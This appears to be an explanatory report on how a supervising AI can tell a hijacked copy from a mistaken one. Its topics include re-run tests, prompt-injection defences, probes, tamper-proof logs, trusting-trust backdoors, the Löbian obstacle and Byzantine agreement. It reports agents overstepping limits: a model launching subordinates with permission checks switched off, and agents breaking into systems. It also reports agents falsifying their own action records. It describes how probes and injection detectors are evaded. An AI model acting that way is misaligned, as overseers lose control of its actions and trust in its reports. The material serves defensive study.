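The supervisor can learn more by repeating the inspection and changing one thing at a time:

1. It starts several fresh copies from the original weights and software, without any saved notes, and gives them the same files.
2. It repeats this with the suspect text removed from the files.
3. It gives the original files to a different model.

The table shows what the results suggest, assuming that the flaw is real.

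| Fresh copies, same files | Fresh copies, suspect text removed | Different model, same files | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most find the flaw | Most find it | Finds it | A random slip, or a problem with the original copy's notes, tools or machine |
| All miss it | Most find it | Finds it | Text that hijacks or misleads this model |
| All miss it | Most find it | Misses it | Text that hijacks or misleads both models |
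| All miss it | All miss it | Finds it | A blind spot or backdoor in the weights, or hostile text still in the files |
| All miss it | All miss it | Misses it | A flaw that is hard to see, or a faulty tool that leaves it out |
| More miss it than usual | Most find it | Varies | Text that works only some of the time |

If the fresh copies find the flaw, the supervisor can give them the original copy's notes and have them try again. If they then miss the flaw, that suggests the original's memory was poisoned.

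The supervisor may not know which text to suspect. In a repository, it can first have ordinary software delete all the comments, since they don't affect how the program runs. If that changes the result, it can restore half of them at a time and find one responsible comment among a thousand in about ten rounds. An attacker can also hide instructions in the names of files or functions, which are harder to remove.

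*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) automates a similar test. Each time a tool returns new content, the system pauses before the agent's next action and restores a saved state. The agent then chooses its action again using a cleaned version of the content, but the action isn't carried out. If the agent no longer proposes the original action, the original content probably caused it. The system then removes the instructions from the content, keeps the useful facts and lets the agent continue.

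They tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted attacks. No attack succeeded, and the agents completed an average of 76.1% of their users' tasks while under attack. The false-alarm rate was between 2.06% and 5.15%. These results assume the attacker can't alter the agent's software or the saved states.

The test works better for unauthorized actions, such as sending private data to a stranger, than for false verdicts. An instruction in a file shouldn't prompt a request to send data, but a verdict on a repository should depend on what the files contain.

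*MELON* (2025) hides the user's request, keeps the content, and checks whether the agent still proposes the same action. In the seven-repository case, the supervisor could give a fresh copy the files without mentioning an inspection. If the copy still reported that the repository was "clean", the files probably contained an instruction to say so. An attacker could evade this check by writing an instruction that applies only when someone asks for a security verdict.

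### When a mistake looks like an attack

Some honest errors produce the same pattern as a hijack. Suppose a developer wrote a comment saying that another function checks the length of the input, and somebody later changed that function so that it no longer does. Every copy believes the comment and misses the flaw, but finds it once the comment is removed.

Re-running has identified the text responsible, but it can't show why somebody wrote it. The repository's history may help. An old comment that used to be true probably wasn't meant to mislead, but one added by the same account and on the same day as the flaw deserves suspicion.

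Removing text can also change a result for reasons unrelated to an attack. *ActGuard* (2026) points out that the same tool output may contain both hostile instructions and guidance the agent needs. If the supervisor deletes a whole file to remove one hostile sentence, it may also delete the steps for running the program. The supervisor should remove as little as possible, and try removing a similar but harmless passage for comparison.

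A blind spot and a backdoor are hard to tell apart because both affect every copy. The supervisor can put the same kind of flaw into an unrelated program. If the copies miss the flaw there too, a blind spot is more likely. If they find it, the original repository may contain a backdoor trigger.

### When a hijack works only sometimes

An attack can also look like a random mistake because it may succeed only some of the time. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, attacked agents built on six open models. With the attack format they studied most closely, the agents carried out the attacker's task in 9% to 30% of runs, depending on the model.

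If a hostile comment works 20% of the time, three fresh copies will all ignore it about half the time (0.8³). The supervisor would need 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. In the repository example, even 14 runs aren't enough, because copies that haven't been hacked also miss the flaw 20% of the time, and the supervisor can't tell whether the comment caused a given miss.

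It has to compare rates instead. Copies would miss the flaw 36% of the time with the comment present (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) and 20% of the time without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the supervisor would need about 120 runs with the comment and 120 without. That is probably too many inspections of a large repository. The supervisor could shorten each run by giving the copies only the flawed function and the suspect comment, although a comment that works in a long file may not work in a short one.

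### One-sided errors and decoys

An attacker wants a particular outcome, so the errors they cause may all favour the same party. Suppose a copy compares bids from two suppliers and makes eight errors that all help the same supplier. If each error were equally likely to help either one, this would happen about once in 128 comparisons. But models can have preferences of their own, as Khan and colleagues found for sources of information. The supervisor should therefore give fresh copies the same bids with the suppliers' names swapped. If the errors still favour the same name, the cause is more likely to be a preference in the model than an instruction in one supplier's bid.

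In the repositories, the supervisor can check who wrote the flaws that the copy missed. If one contributor wrote a tenth of the known flaws but all three of the missed ones, random errors would produce that pattern only once in a thousand cases. The direction of the errors doesn't help here, because even sound copies err only by missing flaws.

Computer security has also long used decoys. The supervisor could leave a fake password where a copy might find it. The password would open nothing, and no honest task would require it. If anyone tries to use it, the harness raises an alarm. False alarms should be rare as long as the assignment is clear. A copy looking for leaked passwords, for example, should report the decoy but might also set off a false alarm by testing it.

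A decoy can expose an attacker who wants access to more systems, but it won't catch a hijacked copy whose only instruction is to report "clean". An alarm from a decoy also doesn't prove that an outsider is involved. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for unauthorized access, and no outside attacker had told them to.

### Reading a model's internal activity

For each token, a model computes long lists of numbers that affect what it writes next. Researchers can train a probe, usually a weighted sum of these numbers, to detect when the model has read a hostile instruction. The model computes the numbers anyway, so running a probe takes little extra computation.

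*Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) reported that a probe on the small model Qwen3-8B caught 97.39% of hijacks with a 5% false-alarm rate. Kale and Vishwanath later showed that such tests can mislead. A formula that ignored the model and used only the length of the text and the position in the conversation did almost as well as probes on the standard test. When they compared each attack with the same moment in a run that had no attack, the standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the harmless cases.

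Adding matched harmless examples to the training data cut this to 17%. At a stricter setting, the improved probes caught a median of 95% of successful attacks in applications they were trained on, and 82% in new ones.

Even an improved probe raises many false alarms if attacks are rare. Kale and Vishwanath calculated that if 1% of tool outputs contained an attack, the improved probes would flag about 74,000 outputs per million at their default setting. At most 10,000 of those could be real attacks. Kale and Vishwanath therefore treat a probe as a first filter that decides which outputs get a slower check that uses more resources.

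To tell a hijacked copy from a mistaken one, the supervisor also needs to know whether the copy obeyed the hostile text, because a copy may read an attacker's instruction, ignore it, and then make an unrelated mistake. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested five methods on two models, using 2,000 attacks per model, and analysed successful and unsuccessful attacks separately. They measured how often each method scored a random attack higher than a random harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

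Scores on successful attacks ranged from 0.519 to 0.949. PIShield, which learns to recognize hostile text, scored 0.898 on unsuccessful attacks against one model but only 0.637 on successful ones. Attention Tracker, which measures whether the model's focus has shifted away from the user's instruction, scored 0.691 on unsuccessful attacks and 0.949 on successful ones. It is closer to what the supervisor needs, though it scored lower on successful attacks against the other model, at 0.887.

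Recognizing an attack doesn't always stop a model from going along with it. Gupta and Tembey cite an earlier analysis of 634 steps in which a probe had detected that the model was reading an attack. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognized the risk but did nothing to defend against it.

Attackers can also design text to evade a probe. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), an attacker with full access to the model added a carefully chosen string to each attack. The probe's detection rate fell from 100% to about 48%, while the model continued to obey. The same string barely affected a filter that read only the text, which suggests that the two together would be harder to evade.

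Other tools try to translate internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the model under examination. One describes the model's internal activity in text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that text. The method revealed cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was taking a test but didn't say so. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions.

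Such tools matter more as models write down less of their thinking. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these translation tools, but its interpretability team said in December 2026 that they were not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

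### Records that the copy can't change

Customers of a company that keeps a model's weights private usually can't see the model's internal activity. *DriftNet* (2026) describes a detector that uses the log of an agent's actions instead, so it can monitor any model. The detector also tries to find where in the log the hijack took place. Both this method and the re-runs depend on an accurate record of what the copy read and did.

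Agents have falsified records of their own actions, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the Hugging Face incident.

The harness should therefore write the log to a machine the copy can't reach. It can also include in each new entry a fingerprint of the previous one, so that changing an old entry alters every fingerprint after it. The supervisor can then detect the change if it keeps the latest fingerprint somewhere safe.

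This protects an entry only after the harness has written it. The harness should therefore record the command the machine received and the output it returned, rather than the command the agent claims to have run, which may be false. The log should also include the exact version of each file, any notes the copy loaded and the recipients of each report, because the supervisor will need these for recovery.

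### Isolation and recovery

The supervisor should act before it has a complete diagnosis, because pausing a copy does little harm and a hijacked one may be spreading its instructions to others. Suppose a full recovery would cost $20,000 and would prevent a $500,000 loss if the copy were hijacked. Recovery is then worthwhile if the chance of a hijack is above 4%. In the earlier calculation, a single false "clean" raised that chance from 2% to about 9%, so the supervisor should begin the recovery unless further tests quickly point to a mistake.

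The supervisor first cuts the copy off from its tools and other copies, and saves its context for the investigation. It then revokes the copy's keys and any other password or key the copy could read. It should do this before starting a replacement, because an attacker with a working key could come back.

The replacement needs weights, software and notes from before the compromise. Restoring the official weights doesn't remove a backdoor that entered during training.

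The supervisor then has to find everything that depended on the copy's work. Suppose the log shows that the fourth copy opened a hostile file at 10:15, saved a note to shared memory at 10:30 and reported "clean" at 10:40. The fifth copy loaded the note at 10:45, and the supervisor approved the release at 11:00. The note, the fifth copy's report and the approval are suspect, but the supervisor can probably keep the fourth copy's work from before 10:15. If the log doesn't show when the compromise began, the supervisor has to go back to the last point where it had good evidence that the copy was sound.

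Recomputing works much like a spreadsheet, where changing one cell updates only the cells that depend on it. The supervisor repeats the fourth inspection without the hostile file's comments, deletes the note, repeats the fifth inspection and reconsiders the release. Delay makes this harder. If each result feeds into two others, one bad report makes 62 more results suspect after five further rounds of work. Recomputing also can't undo some consequences, such as an email that has already been sent.

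### Routine restarts

A supervisor can also restart its copies on a schedule, even when it suspects nothing, to limit how long an undetected hijack can last. A hijack that begins at a random time and ends at the next restart lasts 84 hours on average with weekly restarts and 12 hours with daily ones.

Restarting a hacked copy doesn't keep it safe if the hostile input is still there. Suppose a copy restarts at midnight and reads the same hostile file at 1 a.m. every day. If the file hijacks the copy every time, an attacker controls it for 23 hours a day.

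Restarting can even help the attacker if the hostile comment works only sometimes. A comment with a 20% chance of hijacking a single copy has an 89% chance of hijacking at least one of ten fresh copies that read it in turn.

The supervisor therefore needs to clean the inputs and saved notes as well as the copy. Probes may help find the bad notes. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), probes that each read a single layer of a model scored 0.86 to 0.97 at separating poisoned examples from clean ones, on the scale Gupta and Tembey used. A simpler precaution is to start each copy without notes from earlier sessions unless its task requires them.

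### Limiting the harm when diagnosis fails

The supervisor will sometimes be wrong about whether a copy is hijacked or mistaken, so it should limit what a hijacked copy can do. A copy that inspects a repository needs permission to read the files, but it rarely needs to change them, contact the internet or write to memory that other copies use.

The harness should enforce these limits, because a model may not. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the two models' safety documentation, notes that Mythos 5.1 sometimes started subordinates with their permission checks switched off while trying to finish the user's task. Anthropic found this in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. A supervisor that did the same could remove a subordinate's limits even with no attacker involved, unless the harness prevented it.

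Fixed report formats also help. The harness could accept only "clean", "flawed" or "unfinished", along with the location of any flaw and the number of files the copy couldn't open. This leaves no room for a message telling the supervisor to delete the test logs.

A stronger approach is information-flow control. Ordinary software labels each piece of data with its source and blocks certain actions that depend on untrusted sources. Microsoft's FIDES uses this approach against prompt injection, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

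CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, combines this with a strict separation between planning and reading. One model receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and returns the values the program needs. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks the source of each value and checks a set of rules before each tool call. CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for a system without these protections.

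In the seven-repository case, the program might request a verdict on each repository and approve the release if all seven are "clean". A hostile comment couldn't add a step to this program, so it couldn't make the system delete logs or send out passwords. But it could change the fourth verdict from "flawed" to "clean", and the program would then follow the supervisor's plan and approve the release.

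Attacks that change only a value are also hard for other defences to stop. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) reduced hijacking by adjusting a model's internal activity while it read tool results. The method resisted only 13 of 18 attacks that inserted the attacker's values into otherwise legitimate actions, and Russinovich concluded that systems should also track where such values come from.

The supervisor could add a rule against releasing a program based only on verdicts from copies that read its code. Approval would also require evidence that can't be influenced by a comment in the repository, such as the results of attacks that the harness itself runs against the program.

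## How does the supervisor know that it is sound itself?

The checks described so far rely on the supervisor to choose them, read the results and decide what to do about them, but the supervisor is a copy too. If a backdoor entered the weights during training, the supervisor has it as well. Hostile text can also reach the supervisor through a subordinate's report or the copies' shared notes.

The supervisor could start a fresh copy to check its work. This helps if the problem is only in the supervisor's context, which the fresh copy doesn't have. But to judge whether the supervisor was right to approve a release, the fresh copy has to read much of what the supervisor read, and the same text may hijack it. If the problem is in the weights, the fresh copy has it too. Adding a third copy to check the second doesn't solve this, because each new checker needs checking for the same reason as the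 last.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the weights contain a well-hidden backdoor. A copy will declare the supervisor sound whether or not it has the backdoor, so the chance stays at 1% however many copies approve. A test that the backdoor can't influence can lower that chance. If the test would expose the backdoor 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm, passing it lowers the chance to about 0.4%.

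### A compiler that hides its own flaw

Programmers have known a version of this problem for decades. A compiler is a program that translates human-readable source code into a binary file that a machine can run. Compilers have source code too, and programmers usually compile a new version with the old one.

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how an attacker could hide a flaw in this loop. He used the compiler for the programming language C:

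1. He added code to the compiler's source that detects when it is compiling the login program, and makes that program accept a password he knows.
2. He added more code that detects when the compiler is compiling itself, and inserts both additions into the result.
3. He compiled this source and installed the binary as the official compiler.
4. He deleted both additions from the source.

The source was now clean, but the binary put both additions back whenever anyone recompiled the compiler. Someone could read every line of the source of the compiler and the login program and find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

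Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, writes that nobody ever detected it. A programmer's online notes, *Trusting Trust*, give a different account, in which a colleague noticed that the compiler binary grew by one byte each time it compiled itself.

Wheeler's defence uses a second compiler that has a different history. Henry Spencer proposed the idea in 1998, and Wheeler worked out the details and gave the first public demonstration. Call the suspect compiler A, its published source S, and the second compiler T. The check has three steps:

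1. Compile S with A. The result should be identical to A. If it isn't, the process isn't repeatable and the final comparison won't work.
2. Compile S with T to get a new compiler, B. Its bytes will differ from A's because T translates differently, but B should behave exactly as A is supposed to.
3. Compile S with B, and compare the result with A bit by bit.

If S fully accounts for A, then A and B are versions of the same program, so they should produce the same output from the same input. A takes no part in the last two steps, so it can't insert anything into their output. If A contains Thompson's additions, the final result will not match A.

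T doesn't have to be completely trustworthy. It may contain backdoors, as long as none of them affects how it compiles S. An older version of A is a weaker choice for T, because an attacker may have corrupted an ancestor of both. A match proves only that the binary contains nothing beyond what is in the source, so the binary will still match if somebody wrote a backdoor into the source.

### What carries over to copies of a model

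The harness is ordinary software, so a developer can apply Wheeler's method to it directly. The method is harder to apply to the weights, which correspond roughly to the binary, with the training data and code as the source.

The closest equivalent for weights would be to repeat the whole training run on independent machines and compare the results. This takes as much computing as the original training. The training must also be exactly repeatable, which requires the slower kind of software used in refereed delegation.

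A match would rule out tampering with the weights after training, but not poisoned data. If an attacker had planted 250 malicious documents in the data, both runs would learn the same backdoor. An expert can search a compiler's source for a backdoor, but nobody can read a model's training data and work out all the behaviour it will produce. For example, a student model learned to prefer owls from number sequences that never mentioned them.

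Those sequences also suggest how a model's backdoor could reproduce itself, as Thompson's did, if a developer trains a new model on text the first one wrote.

The supervisor can't replace the repeated training run with a model from another company, because two independently trained models never have matching weights. It can compare only their behaviour, which differs for many harmless reasons, and a backdoor may not affect behaviour until its trigger appears. A different model is still a better checker than another copy, but the comparison can't show conclusively whether the supervisor is sound. Wheeler's warning about older versions also applies here, since an earlier release of the same model may have learned from the same poisoned data.

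### Why a reasoner can't vouch for its own proofs

The regress also has a version in mathematical logic. Suppose the supervisor accepts only what it can prove from a fixed set of axioms, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the counting numbers. A copy with the same axioms reports that it has proved a statement *P*, but doesn't send the proof. To use such reports, the supervisor would like a general rule that whatever its copy proves is true:

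□*P* → *P*, for every statement *P*

Here □*P* means "there is a proof of *P* from our axioms". The copy has the same axioms as the supervisor, so the rule also covers the supervisor's own proofs.

Löb's theorem shows that the supervisor can't safely adopt this rule. In words, if the axioms prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", they already prove *P*. In symbols, with ⊢ meaning "the axioms prove":

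If ⊢ □*P* → *P*, then ⊢ *P*

A supervisor that adopts the rule for every *P* can therefore prove every *P*, including 0 = 1. The proof uses a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *L* is provable, then *P*". Logicians can construct such self-referring sentences with a method due to Kurt Gödel. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose *L* is provable. Then "if *L* is provable, then *P*" is provable, because it is equivalent to *L*. The axioms can also confirm that *L* is provable, by checking its proof. Together these give a proof of *P*, so □*L* → □*P*.
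2. The rule supplies □*P* → *P*, so □*L* → *P*.
3. That statement is equivalent to *L*, so the supervisor has now proved *L*.
4. Since *L* has a proof, □*L* is true, and the supervisor can prove that too. Step 2 then gives *P*.

The argument holds whatever *P* is. The supervisor could safely add a rule that everything the *old* axioms prove is true, if those axioms are sound. But the rule would itself be a new axiom, and a copy that also had it could prove things the rule doesn't cover.

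The supervisor can still check a proof that it can see by going through the steps, and so prove *P* for itself. The obstacle arises only for proofs it hasn't seen, including those a future copy has yet to find.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied that last case in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, which considers agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which build others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Suppose an agent acts only after proving that an action is safe. Before building a successor with the same axioms and policy, it would try to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem blocks this proof, a difficulty that became known as the Löbian obstacle.

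Fallenstein (2013), in *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, uses a parable to explain why the obstacle may be reasonable. A mathematician believes a theorem because her thesis advisor told her it was true. The advisor, who reasons exactly as she does, heard it from her own advisor, and the chain goes back forever. Everyone has carefully confirmed that the previous person was reliable, but nobody has ever proved the theorem. A system that trusted unseen proofs without limit would accept the theorem.

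### Ways around the obstacle

One solution is to give each subordinate weaker axioms than its supervisor. Let *T*₁ be some basic axioms *T*₀ plus the rule that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, and let *T*₂ extend *T*₁ in the same way. A supervisor with *T*₂ can trust a subordinate with *T*₁, which can trust one with *T*₀. The agent with *T*₀ can't trust any others by this method, and no subordinate is an exact copy of its supervisor.

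The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested a different approach that keeps every agent's axioms equally strong. An agent may act if it has proved that the action is safe, or proved that this is provable, and so on through any number of layers. Each report must state its number of layers. A copy that relies on a report numbered 1,584 must number its own at least 1,585. Anyone who follows the chain back will reach zero, where an agent proved that the action itself is safe. Fallenstein points out that without the number, the agent still can't use the report.

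The supervisor could also give up certainty. If it believes that each link in a chain of unseen proofs is 99.9% reliable, and the links fail independently, it can give a chain of 100 links about a 90% chance of being right. Its confidence falls as the chain gets longer, until it needs to see a proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would pass their properties on to the agents they build. The paper sketches some basic results of this kind for agents that choose whatever they expect to have the best outcome.

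Two further results show how a reasoner can have limited trust in itself. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues proved that a system can hold consistent beliefs about its own probabilities as long as it knows them only to within a tiny margin. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove them. Roughly, if it learned that its later self would give a statement at least a 90% chance, it would now give the statement about a 90% chance or more. That guarantee holds only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

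Löb's theorem barely limits a supervisor that is a language model. The model doesn't derive its beliefs from axioms, and it can think a report is 98% likely to be true without accepting a rule that all such reports are true. The theorem also describes a sound reasoner that can't justify trusting an equally sound one, whereas supervisors in experiments often trusted unsound subordinates too much. The theorem would matter more for an AI that had to prove a rewritten version of itself safe before running it.

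Weaver's numbering does suggest a useful habit for ordinary systems. A copy that reports files as "clean" should state whether it inspected them or is repeating what another copy told it. Otherwise, several copies could confidently tell a supervisor that a repository is clean when no copy has opened it.

### Can a model notice that someone has tampered with it?

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) also tested whether models can detect interference with their own internal activity. Lindsey recorded a model's activity when someone mentioned a word such as "bread", and subtracted its average activity for other words. The difference was a list of numbers that represented the idea of bread. Lindsey then added these numbers to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an "injected thought".

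With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the word about 20% of the time. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. But the model had been told in the prompt that an injection might take place, and an attacker wouldn't give that warning. When it was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it seemed to notice the injection in 2 of 50 trials.

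A detector like this is more useful when it raises an alarm than when it doesn't. If the chance of tampering is 1% and the model detects 20% of tampering, the absence of an alarm lowers the chance only to 0.8%.

Several later studies used much the same test on open-weight models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tried it on two very large ones. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts of a model that produce the answer. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained models to detect injections.

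| Study | Model | Noticed an injection | Also named the idea | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | At least 20% | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, refusals removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
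| Rivera and Africa | Qwen 2.5 32B, trained to detect | 95.5% | 71.2% | 0% |

The settings differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Lederman and Mahowald's figures come from the best layer for each measure and exclude incoherent answers. Some of the false-alarm counts also come from few trials. A model that raised false alarms 9% of the time would have a 6% chance of raising none in 30 trials.

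The models were better at detecting that something was odd than at identifying what it was. When Qwen3-235B detected an injection but named the wrong idea, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Macar and colleagues found that a model's training to refuse requests also suppressed its reports of injections. Removing the refusals made detection much more likely but introduced false alarms. If 1% of copies had been tampered with, an alarm from the modified Gemma model would be correct only about 8% of the time.

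Some of the apparent self-knowledge may be a general sensitivity to anything unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with an idea, but nobody changed its internal activity. Models often reported these prompts as injections, and they couldn't reliably tell the two apart even when the answer options included both. A supervisor could still use a vague alarm as a reason to investigate, but the alarm wouldn't show whether to replace the software or look for hostile text.

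*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave three models the harder task of identifying which of ten words in a prompt the researchers had interfered with. The models were right 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing, so they had more than a general tendency to report something odd. But they also reported interference in 11% to 37% of the trials that had none.

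Training greatly improved detection, but only for injections that resembled the training examples. Rivera and Africa's detector almost never caught injections built sufficiently differently, so an attacker could evade it by using another kind. Detecting injections didn't help the models resist them, either. Injections meant to push Qwen 2.5 32B towards wrong answers succeeded 21.2% of the time before the detection training and 34.8% afterwards. Part of the reason is that the untrained model often produced gibberish under strong interference, while the trained one stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

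A model may also register interference without reporting it. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) replaced the word "the" with unrelated words while 19 models were writing their answers. Every model became less certain about what to write next, but fewer than 0.1% of the replies stated that someone had substituted a word. One model that found "Rowboat" in its answer apologized and said it had meant to write "That's all!" Others blamed a typo or the user's question. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a state representing pain into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour and remained detectable in its internal activity, but the model rarely reported it more often than in comparison trials.

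An attacker who controls the harness could instead rewrite a copy's earlier messages. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) planted text in which a model appeared to argue for a choice it normally rejects. Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 9% to 35% of these insertions as foreign, depending on where the researchers put them, with no false alarms. With stronger prompting, it recognized up to 95% of the insertions placed in its reasoning. In more realistic tasks, its judgements depended partly on stray formatting tags, which a careful attacker could remove. In one of these tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite error and denied having written most of its own successful programming work.

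An attacker with enough access can even fake the evidence a model uses to judge whether it wrote something. When Lindsey put the word "bread" into a model's answer, the model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the idea of bread beforehand, the model often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for choosing it.

Most of these experiments interfered with a normal model while it was running. A backdoor in the weights may be harder for the model to notice, because it has no earlier, sound state to compare itself with. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) proposes a direct test of "backdoor self-awareness", which is whether a model can name its own trigger before anyone uses it. A hijacked copy presents another problem, because it has only read some text, as it normally does, and nobody has altered its internal activity from outside.

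### Where the regress has to stop

Checking has to stop at a root of trust outside the copy. Whoever relies on the system has to assume that this root is sound, because checking it would require another root. The three main candidates for the root require different assumptions.

| Root of trust | What it can contribute | What one has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Attestation of the weights and software that are running | The chipmaker is honest, nobody has extracted the keys, and the list of approved software is right |
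| A different AI system | A judgement from other weights | It doesn't share the flaw, the attacker hasn't reached it too, and it is good enough to notice a problem |
| People | A judgement about whether the work and the system are acceptable | They are honest and competent, have enough time, and see the real evidence |

Hardware can't help if the approved weights already contain a backdoor. Thompson also warned that a well-hidden flaw in microcode, the lowest-level instructions inside a processor, would be almost impossible to detect. He suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. But people are a poor basis for trust if they read only the supervisor's summary, because a compromised supervisor can leave out whatever would expose it. They need to see the original logs and test results.

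Wheeler proposed that trusted organizations check compilers and publish fingerprints of the ones that pass. A user who doubts one organization can ask another to repeat the check. Organizations could do the same for a harness or a set of weights, though a fingerprint of the weights would show only that the file is the one they examined.

Even a good root of trust can't make the supervisor certain that it is sound. Anything the supervisor learns about the root arrives through its own context, which an attacker may control, and it has to interpret that information with weights that may be unsound. The people who run the system can judge this better because they can examine the supervisor from outside.

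The supervisor also shouldn't be the one to decide when to ask for an outside check, since a compromised supervisor could avoid asking. In the seven-repository case, the harness should block the release until it receives an outside approval that the supervisor can't produce or forge.

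## Can copies act together when some are compromised?

Agreeing on a decision is harder for the copies than judging whether to believe a single report. Suppose the seven copies must decide among themselves whether to release a program, because they can't assume the supervisor is sound. One copy will publish the program and another will move customers to it, so they must make the same choice. A compromised copy could tell the first that everyone has approved the release and tell the second that it has been canceled.

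This is an example of a Byzantine fault, in which a component may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different components. The name comes from a puzzle in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982).

### Why three generals can't cope with one traitor

Generals of the Byzantine army have surrounded a city and can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends each lieutenant an order to attack or retreat, and the lieutenants can then tell one another what they heard. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors who may say anything. The loyal ones need a procedure that guarantees two things:

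- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

Every message arrives, and the recipient knows who sent it. But the messages are unsigned, so a lieutenant can't prove to anyone else what the commander told him.

With one commander and two lieutenants, a single traitor can defeat any procedure. The table shows two cases.

| Message | Lieutenant 2 is the traitor | The commander is the traitor |
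|---|---|---|
| Commander to Lieutenant 1 | "Attack" | "Attack" |
| Commander to Lieutenant 2 | "Attack" | "Retreat" |
| Lieutenant 2 to Lieutenant 1 | "He told me to retreat" (a lie) | "He told me to retreat" (the truth) |

Lieutenant 1 hears the same things in both cases, so he must act the same way in both. When Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, the commander is loyal, so Lieutenant 1 must attack. He must therefore also attack when the commander is the traitor. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat if the commander tells him to, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. So when the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats. Further questions don't help, because a traitor can keep telling the same lie.

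Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this one often go wrong in this field, and refer readers to the rigorous proof in their earlier paper. Engineers generally assumed that three computers could tolerate a fault in one of them until Pease, Shostak and Lamport published *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980).

### How four generals can

With a third lieutenant, this procedure works:

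1. The commander sends his order to all three lieutenants.
2. Each lieutenant tells the other two which order he received.
3. Each lieutenant now has three versions of the order, one from the commander and two from his colleagues, and obeys the majority. A missing order counts as "retreat".

Suppose Lieutenant 3 is the traitor and the commander orders an attack. Lieutenants 1 and 2 each receive "attack" from the commander and from each other, so Lieutenant 3 can't change the majority.

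Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and tells Lieutenants 1 and 2 to attack but Lieutenant 3 to retreat. All three lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they heard, so each ends up with two "attack" orders and one "retreat" order, and they all attack. The commander can choose which order the lieutenants follow, but he can't make them follow different orders.

Coping with *f* traitors takes at least 3*f* + 1 generals. For example, six generals can't cope with two traitors, because three can't cope with one. If six could, three generals could each play the parts of two of the six. A single traitor among the three would then control only two parts, which the six-general procedure could handle.

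Seven generals can cope with two traitors, but they need another round, in which the lieutenants relay the messages they received from one another. The commander sends 6 messages, the lieutenants send 30 to relay his order, and they send another 120 to relay those 30. Any procedure that copes with *f* traitors may need *f* + 1 rounds.

### What signatures change

A traitor in the three-general case succeeds because nobody can prove who lied. If the commander has to sign his orders, Lieutenant 2 can't invent a "retreat" order. If the commander sends two different orders, the lieutenants can catch him by showing each other the signed copies. They then apply a rule they agreed on in advance, such as "if the orders conflict, retreat", so both do the same thing.

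If messages are signed, loyal generals can agree on what the commander ordered no matter how many traitors there are. To combine several opinions by majority vote, they must still outnumber the traitors, so a group with *f* traitors needs at least 2*f* + 1 participants.

This works only if messages arrive within a known time. When delays have no known limit, a group again needs 3*f* + 1 members, as Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) note in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*. The reason involves the quorum, which is the number of members who must sign a decision before it counts.

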